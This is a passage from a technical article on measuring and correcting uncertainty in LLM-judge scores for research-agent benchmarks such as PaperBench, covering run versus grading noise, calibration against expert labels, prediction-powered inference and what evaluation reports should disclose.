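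Messing lists PaperBench among the benchmarks whose standard errors cover only repeated runs, and advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty. Leaving out other sources of variation can change conclusions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but Messing's intervals, which also covered the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, separated none.

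The right error bar depends on the claim. The 1.0-point error suits a claim about these 20 papers under this judge, and the 2.0-point error suits a claim about similar papers. Treating all 60 scores as independent gives 1.3 points, which is too large for the first claim and too small for the second. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, showed the same problem on a larger scale. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, and the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as they should be for those 99 problems and about half as wide as they should be for new ones.

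Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much repetition can achieve when the set of problems stays the same. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between problems and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between repeats on a problem, going from one repeat to infinitely many divides the variance of the score by

$$1 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}.$$

The median value was 1.34, enough to narrow an interval by 14%. For Claude's PaperBench runs, the value is 1.67, enough to narrow it by 23%, with the judge's noise included in $\sigma_w^2$. Claude's standard error for papers in general would be 2.3 points with one run per paper, 2.0 with three and 1.8 with unlimited runs, so most of the possible gain comes from the first few runs.

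### Replica's measurement of judge noise

Falck and colleagues measured both parts in one experiment. They took 16 groups of runs from a late stage of Faraday's training, each containing eight attempts at the same task. Their rubric judge and their simpler judge then each scored every attempt eight times. For each group, they calculated the share of the variance that came from judge noise when the evaluator averages $m$ gradings per run. In the notation above, this is

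$$\frac{\sigma_g^2/m}{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_g^2/m}.$$

Falck and colleagues plot these shares instead of listing them, and the rubric judge's share is lower at every $m$. The simpler judge needed eight gradings to reach the same share that the rubric judge reached with three. By the formula, the simpler judge's noise, relative to the differences between runs, was therefore about 2.7 (8/3) times the rubric judge's. For example, if the rubric judge's share were 40% with one grading, the simpler judge's would be 64%. Three gradings from the rubric judge and eight from the simpler judge would bring both shares down to 18%.

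A low share can mean that the judge scores consistently or that it spreads the runs' scores further apart. Like the intraclass correlation, the share also depends on how much the submissions differ.

From step 491 of Faraday's training, Falck and colleagues averaged three gradings of each run instead of one. Repeated gradings are more useful in training than in evaluation. The training method compares each run with the others in its group and reinforces what the higher-scoring ones did, so a wrong score for one run rewards the wrong behaviour. In an evaluation, usually only the average over runs matters, and independent grading errors partly cancel in that average. The switch to three gradings coincided with a new way of assigning credit within each run, so it isn't possible to tell from the training record how much the extra gradings helped by themselves.

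*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separates the same two sources of variance for three models, on office tasks rather than research tasks. A panel of three judges scored the answers. Collecting new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading the old ones, so the benchmark uses its budget for new answers. The ratio would probably be lower with a single judge, because a panel averages away some of the grading noise.

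### Another grading or another run

Suppose runs have a standard deviation of 0.08 and gradings one of 0.02. The first number is slightly above PaperBench's pooled values. The second matches the gap below which Falck and colleagues treated two scores as too close to distinguish from judge noise. One run graded once then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.02^2} = 0.0825.$$

Grading the run three times lowers this to 0.0808, a reduction of about 2%. Adding a second run instead, and grading each run once, lowers it to 0.0583, a reduction of 29%.

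A run also costs more than a grading. If a run costs $c_{\text{run}}$ and a grading $c_g$, the whole design costs $R(c_{\text{run}} + Jc_g)$. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the number of gradings per run is

$$J^* = \frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{run}}}{c_g}}.$$

With PaperBench's 2025 costs of $400 per run and $66 per grading, the square root is 2.46, so $J^*$ is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.6. Since every run needs at least one grading, it is best to grade each run once and spend the rest of the budget on more runs. The table compares three ways to spend about $1,400 on one paper, with errors in percentage points.

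| Design | Cost | Standard error, grading SD 2 | Standard error, grading SD 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 runs, 1 grading each | $1,398 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 runs, 4 gradings each | $1,328 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 run, 15 gradings | $1,390 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

With a larger budget, grading every run a second time is worth its cost when $\sigma_g$ exceeds $\sqrt{2c_g/c_{\text{run}}}$ times $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. At these prices, the threshold is $0.57\,\sigma_{\text{run}}$, or 4.6 points if the run standard deviation is 8. A third grading is worth its cost only when $\sigma_g$ is about as large as $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. On PaperBench Code-Dev, where grading costs $10 and Starace and colleagues expect a run to cost about $200, the threshold for a second grading falls to 2.5 points.

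An evaluator who misjudges the grading noise loses little precision. If PaperBench's judge were as noisy as the one in *RubricAtlas*, at 4.1 points, the run standard deviation behind Claude's 6.6 points would be 5.2, and $J^*$ would be about 2. Even then, two gradings per run would lower the standard error by only 4% compared with spending the same money on singly graded runs. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly flat curve for repeated runs and concluded that the main reason to repeat them was to estimate the variances. The same reasoning supports regrading a sample of submissions even when regrading all of them would waste money.

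The budget can also be spent on new papers. Zhou and colleagues apply the same rule with problems in place of runs and runs in place of gradings. Suppose a new PaperBench rubric takes 60 hours of work at $100 an hour. Claude's variances then give an optimum of 2.9 runs per paper for evaluating one agent, close to the three that Starace and colleagues used. Spreading the cost of each rubric over six agents lowers the optimum to 1.2, so it is better to write more rubrics and run each agent once or twice per paper.

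Evaluators who already have several runs can reduce the influence of a single judge at almost no extra cost by having a different judge grade each run, as Zhu and colleagues do. They tested this with five judge calls per MT-Bench question, repeatedly drawing subsets of their data and checking whether the top-ranked model matched the full panel's choice. The top model differed from the panel's choice in 51% of draws when one judge graded five answers, in 27% when five judges graded the same answer, and in 20% when five judges each graded a different answer. The last design needs five answers per question instead of one, which is cheap for a chatbot but expensive for a research agent.

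Three similarly priced judges could each grade one of an agent's three PaperBench runs for the same cost as one judge grading all three. On each paper, each judge should grade the same number of runs from every agent. Rotating judges this way does not remove errors they all share. It also adds their differences in severity to the spread between runs, so that spread would overstate the agent's own variation.

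### Comparing two agents under one judge

When the same judge grades two agents on the same tasks, its severity and the tasks' difficulty cancel out of the gap between them, but run and grading noise do not. For two agents with equal variances and $T$ tasks, the gap has variance

$$\frac{2}{T}\left(\sigma_{at}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{RJ}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{at}^2$ is the variance of an agent's particular strengths and weaknesses on single tasks, as this judge sees them. The noise terms are twice as large as for one agent's score. Any agent-by-judge interaction comes on top of this.

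*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models question by question, because this can remove much of the noise from the choice of questions. In PaperBench's run tables, Claude leads o1 by 6.6 points on average, although o1 scored higher on five of the 20 papers. The standard error of this lead is 2.6 points if the two sets of paper averages are treated as independent. It falls to 2.0 when the scores are subtracted paper by paper, because papers that were hard for one agent tended to be hard for the other. The 95% interval for the lead is then 2.5 to 10.7 points, so Claude would probably still rank above o1 on similar papers under the same judge.

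Once the shared difficulty is gone, run and grading noise make up a larger part of the error. They cause 18% of the variance in Claude's own score but 42% of the variance in its lead over o1. Unlimited runs would lower the standard error of Claude's score by about 10%, and that of the lead by 24%, from 2.0 points to 1.5. Extra runs therefore help more with ranking agents than with estimating a single agent's level.

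A consistent grading mistake cancels out only if it affects both agents equally. If both agents' optimisers win on eleven of twelve datasets, the lenient Judge B from the optimiser example gives each agent 20 undeserved points, and the gap between them is unchanged. If agent P's optimiser wins on eleven datasets but agent Q's wins on three, only P gains the 20 points.

In *RubricAtlas*, most of the difference in severity between the two judges canceled when comparing agents. Only one pair of agents that the first judge scored more than one point apart changed order under the second, and that pair was less than two points apart. Repeat-grading noise alone gives the gap between two agents a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the reversal is weak evidence of a consistent difference in how the judges rank those agents.

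## Correcting scores and reporting uncertainty

Extra runs and extra gradings don't remove a judge's bias, but an evaluator can estimate the bias by having experts grade some of the same submissions. Comparing the expert's and the judge's verdicts on each criterion in this calibration sample shows how often the judge is wrong and in which direction. The evaluator can then correct the scores of submissions that only the judge has graded.

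### Inverting the judge's error rates

For a judge with sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, the expected score is a straight-line function of the true score. Solving for the true score gives the estimator that Lee and colleagues recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{S + \hat{q}_0 - 1}{\hat{q}_0 + \hat{q}_1 - 1}.$$

Here $S$ is the share of criteria that the judge passes, and the hats mark estimates from the calibration sample. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

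Let $J$ stand for the denominator of this estimator. If the judge graded $n$ criteria, and the calibration sample contains $m_1$ met and $m_0$ unmet ones, the variance of the corrected score is about

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{S(1-S)}{n} + \frac{(1-\hat{T})^2\,\hat{q}_0(1-\hat{q}_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\hat{T}^2\,\hat{q}_1(1-\hat{q}_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance to either side. The first term comes from the limited number of criteria the judge graded, and the other two come from the limited number of expert labels.

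Suppose a judge passes 400 of 1,000 equally weighted criteria. In a separate calibration sample, it passes 90 of 100 met criteria and rejects 80 of 100 unmet ones. The corrected score is (0.4 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 28.6%, with an interval from 19.2% to 38.0%. An interval based on the judge's verdicts alone would run from 37% to 43%, which looks much more precise but doesn't account for the judge's bias. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration count and about two passes and two failures to the judge's count, then shift the interval's centre slightly. In this example, their method gives an interval from 18.0% to 37.3%.

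Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the unmet criteria, because they outnumber the met ones and the judge is less accurate on them. A calibration sample of 136 unmet and 64 met criteria would shrink the plain interval from ±9.4 points to ±8.7 for the same labeling effort.

The denominator $J$ is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The interval therefore widens quickly as the judge approaches chance. The table assumes a true score of 30%, 1,000 judged criteria and 100 labels of each kind.

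| Sensitivity and specificity | Youden's index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | ±4.8 points |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | ±6.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | ±11.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | ±18.7 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | ±39.7 |

Experts who graded 200 random criteria from the same submissions and ignored the judge would get ±6.4 points. Only the best judge in the table clearly beats that. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition. When both rates equal $q$ and the judge's verdicts are unlimited, the correction is more precise than the labels alone only if

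$$T(1-T) > \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

The judge must be right on at least 85.4% of criteria when the true score is 50%, 89% when it is 20%, and 93% when it is 10%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none met the condition. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even a small model met it.

This correction is useful mainly because it can reuse old labels, since the calibration sample and the new submissions can have different true scores. But the judge's error rates must be the same on both. If JudgeEval's figure of 0.83 is used for both sensitivity and specificity, the 2.6% score of PaperBench's weakest agent becomes −22%. An impossible value like this is a sign that the rates don't carry over.

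### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without estimating error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine-made predictions and few real measurements. For rubric scores, the judge's totals are the predictions and the experts' totals are the measurements. With $N$ submissions that only the judge graded and $n$ that an expert graded too, the estimate is

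$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}} S_s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{both}} (T_s - S_s),$$

where $S_s$ and $T_s$ are the judge's and the expert's totals for submission $s$. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{T} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{T-S}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose the judge averages 40% on 80 submissions that only it graded. On 20 others, chosen at random, it averages 42% and the expert averages 33%. The judge's scores are therefore 9 points too high on average, and subtracting 9 from 40% gives a corrected score of 31%. If the standard deviation is 20 points for the totals and 10 points for the differences between expert and judge, the interval around the corrected score is ±6.2 points, compared with ±8.8 using the expert's 20 totals alone.

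A judge that tracks the expert poorly makes the result worse than having no judge. If the differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would be ±9.8. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's totals by a weight $\lambda$, which it chooses from the data:

$$\hat{T}_\lambda = \bar{T}_{\text{both}} + \lambda\,(\bar{S}_{\text{judge only}} - \bar{S}_{\text{both}}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the expert's average, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original estimate. The best weight is 0.7 in the first case, with an interval of ±5.5 points, and 0.4 in the second, with an interval of ±7.8 points.

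Prediction-powered inference works for partial credit and weighted totals, whereas the formula with sensitivity and specificity needs met-or-unmet verdicts. It makes no assumption about how the judge errs, but the average difference between the judge's scores and the true scores must be the same in the labelled and unlabelled work. Randomly sampling the labelled work from one agent's submissions ensures this, but using labels from other work may not. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 scores calibration submissions at 60% when their true score is 50%, a difference of 10 points. The same judge scores an agent at 42% when its true score is 20%. Subtracting 10 points gives 32%, while the formula with sensitivity and specificity recovers 20%.

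### How many labels a judge can save

If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores and $N_{\text{all}}$ the total number of graded units, $n$ expert labels combined with the judge's scores are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,(1 - n/N_{\text{all}})}$$

labels without a judge. In the example with 20 labels among 100 submissions, $\rho$ is 0.875, so the 20 labels are worth about 52. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the formula in simulations. A judge with $\rho^2 = 0.4$ made each label worth about 1.5, and one below 0.2 was hardly worth using.

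Adding more judge ratings can't make up for a weak correlation ($\rho$) between judge and expert ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that 65 expert ratings and 2,000 judge ratings match the precision of 200 expert ratings if $\rho^2$ is 0.7. Reaching that precision still takes at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 expert ratings, however many ratings the judge adds.

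The saving also depends on the share of criteria the agent meets. A judge that is right on 83% of both met and unmet criteria has a $\rho^2$ of 0.44 when half the criteria are met, so each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge. When only a tenth are met, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.22 and each label is worth at most 1.3. The correlation between total scores may be higher because some errors on single criteria cancel. Evaluators should therefore measure the correlation on whatever unit they sample.

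Dorner et al. prove a related limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. With a judge that is right on 85% of a rubric's criteria, this limit would apply to an agent that meets 90% of them but not to one that meets 20%. The limit will therefore matter more as agents improve.

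Judge scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with experts. Arawjo simulated comparisons between agents with no true difference. On rating scales, tests on raw judge scores found false differences most often when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90. For met-or-unmet verdicts, higher agreement reduced false differences, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced them 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This is probably because a consistent judge has little random noise, so even a small bias towards one agent looks statistically significant.

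The evaluator must also not have used the labels to tune the judge. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt after reading its disagreements with the experts, the judge will agree with the experts more often on those submissions than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on a separate set.

### One calibration sample for several agents

Applying the same estimated error rates to every agent can widen a false gap between their scores. In the earlier example, agents P and Q both have a true score of 30%, but the judge is more lenient with P's unmet criteria and reports 41% for P and 34% for Q. Correcting both scores with error rates estimated from Q's submissions gives 30% for Q and 38.8% for P. P's false lead grows from 7 points to 8.8 because the formula divides it by Youden's index, which is 0.8 for Q. Adding more labels from Q would narrow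 the interval around the false lead but would not remove it.

In general, if the calibration sample comes from agent Q, the error in P's corrected score is

$$\frac{T_P\,(q_{1,P}-q_{1,Q}) - (1-T_P)(q_{0,P}-q_{0,Q})}{q_{0,Q}+q_{1,Q}-1}.$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this formula and studies the problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Mistral Large then read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The true gap in accuracy between the two models is known from the answer key. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

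| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Qwen's error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| *PPI++* with each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. As a result, the shared correction gave Qwen a large and apparently certain lead, although Gemma was the better model. *PPI++* used no more labels than the shared correction and correctly put Gemma ahead, but it exaggerated the lead so much that its interval missed the true value. The judge's Youden's index was only 0.09 for Gemma, which is too low for any method to extract much from its verdicts.

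The mathematics result is more worrying because the warning signs were weak. The two models were almost tied, and the judge's Youden index was 0.40 for one and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats similar error rates as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration sample. When two agents are close, even a small difference in the judge's error rates between them can produce a false winner.

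Correcting every research agent's scores with JudgeEval's error rates would use the same design. It is safer to label some of each agent's own submissions, on the same papers for every agent, and use prediction-powered inference. If labelling submissions for every agent is too expensive, Fiedler's results support reporting the gap as unresolved rather than choosing the correction that gives the clearest answer.

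### Weights and dependent criteria

A rubric score is a weighted sum, so the correction has to use the same weights. With the error-rate formula, this means weighting each labelled criterion by its rubric weight when estimating sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference on whole submissions needs no change, because each total already includes the weights.

Experts may instead label only some criteria in each submission. If an expert checks criterion $i$ with a known probability $\pi_i$, the corrected total is

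$$\hat{T} = \sum_i w_i v_i + \sum_{i\ \text{checked}} \frac{w_i}{\pi_i}\,(t_i - v_i),$$

which adds the rubric's weights to the estimator that Kim uses. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a criterion that carries 20% of the total, and the expert has an even chance of checking it. Half the time the correction adds 40 points, and otherwise it adds nothing. It averages out to the right 20 points over many submissions, but it is useless for correcting a single one.

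The variance formula for the inverted error rates treats criteria as independent, although errors within a research submission often share a cause. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) reports a test on a face-recognition system that identified politicians in television news, where neighbouring images resemble each other. Standard 95% *PPI++* intervals, which assume independence, contained the true value less than 60% of the time. The paper's version adds up the errors within each group of related items before computing the variance, and it allows groups that are only partly labelled.

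Evaluators can also handle the dependence by resampling. They draw papers at random with replacement, as many as in the original set, and keep all of each paper's runs, gradings and expert labels. They then recompute the corrected score, repeat both steps several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two agents, they draw the same papers for both. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) advises defining groups at the highest level that is still independent. That level is the paper for a claim about similar papers in general, and the submission, drawn separately within each paper, for a claim about this fixed set of papers.

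Resampling can't make up for a small sample. In Arawjo's simulations, intervals from resampling were often unreliable below 100 items, and PaperBench has 20 papers and JudgeEval has five. With so few papers, a sensible check is to compute an interval from the spread of the corrected paper scores using Student's $t$ distribution, which allows for small samples.

### Which submissions to label first

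Expert time is the main constraint. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items for each condition and reports no corrected statistics below 15. If each item is a whole submission that takes an expert 12 hours to label, 30 items would take 360 hours per agent and cost $36,000 at $100 an hour. Those 30 submissions would be half of the 60 that PaperBench collected from each agent in its main experiment.

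Labelling part of many submissions is usually better than labelling all of a few. Suppose a submission has 400 equally weighted criteria, and an expert needs four hours to get to know the work and eight more to grade every criterion. In 120 hours, the expert could grade ten submissions in full, or 42 randomly chosen criteria in each of 24 submissions. If the judge's errors within a submission have a correlation of 0.1, the 4,000 labels from the first plan carry about as much information as 98 independent labels, while the 1,008 from the second carry as much as about 198.

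The first labels should come from a random sample of each agent's submissions, because the correction depends on random sampling. After a small pilot, the evaluator can label more submissions where the judge and the experts differ most, as long as each submission's probability of selection is known. Kim calculates that this reduces the number of labels needed by at most 13%, but the calculation assumes that scores vary equally in every group.

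Research submissions often break that assumption. Suppose 40 of an agent's 60 submissions barely run, and the difference between expert and judge scores has a standard deviation of 2 points on those 40 and 10 points on the other 20. With 14 labels, sampling in proportion to group size gives nine to the first group and five to the second, and the average correction has a standard error of 1.35 points. Assigning four labels to the first group and ten to the second lowers the standard error to 0.98. Each label then represents ten submissions in the first group and two in the second.

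The choice of which further labels to collect should depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. If two agents have close scores, experts should grade both agents' submissions on the same papers. Under an all-must-pass rule, they should check every submission that is one or two verdicts away from passing. If one criterion carries 40% of the total in a weighted rubric, they should check it in every sampled submission. Experts also have to keep labelling as new agents are added. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves, for rankings based on human preferences, that an imperfect judge can reduce the rate of human sampling but not replace it.

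### What papers disclose

Most papers don't give readers enough information to apply any of this. Anand's audit used five search queries, fixed in advance, to find 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. A language model coded a random sample, in which 227 papers compared systems using a judge. Of these, 19.8% stated whether the evaluation was run more than once. A person who coded 30 papers without seeing the model's answers found a rate of 16.7%. Both figures may be too high, because they include papers that repeated gradings only to swap the order of two answers. Some authors may have repeated their evaluations without saying so.

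By contrast, 91.2% of the papers named the judge model and 70.0% gave the number of items. Only 45.8% reported any uncertainty, although the human coder put the figure at 67%. The papers cover AI evaluation in general, so reporting rates for research benchmarks may be higher or lower.

Error bars can also understate uncertainty. Anand found that resampling only the items understates the smallest detectable difference by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8, because it ignores variation from the judge. In Messing's safety and political-text examples, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also covered the choice of prompt and judge. Adding items made the ordinary intervals miss the true value more often, because they narrowed around an estimate that still depended on one judge and one prompt.

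### What a report should state

- The judge's exact model version, prompt, tools, file access and time limit, because a change in any of them can shift the scores.
- The rubric, its weights, and the rule for combining verdicts, including ties, because the same verdicts can give very different totals.
- The number of runs per task and of gradings per run, as separate figures, because regrading one run says nothing about how much the agent's work varies.
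- The repeat-grading standard deviation, and whether response caching was off, because stored answers make a noisy judge look perfectly consistent.
- The raw score beside the corrected one, with the name of the correction, because a correction based on few labels can add more error than it removes.
- How many submissions and criteria the experts labelled for each agent, and how the evaluators chose them, because the correction is only as good as that sample.
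- Whether anyone adjusted the judge or rubric after seeing those labels, because the remaining errors would then look smaller than they are.
- Sensitivity and specificity for each agent, computed with the rubric's weights and given with intervals, because a single average can hide a judge that favours one agent.
- How often two experts agreed on the same criteria, because a correction towards unreliable labels is itself unreliable.
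- What each interval covers and which unit the evaluators resampled, because an interval for these papers under this judge is narrower than one for new papers or other judges.
- The scores from a second judge on at least some submissions from every agent, because one judge's scores can't reveal which agents it favours.
- The individual verdicts, from judges and experts alike, because other researchers can then recompute the score with different weights, corrections or groupings.
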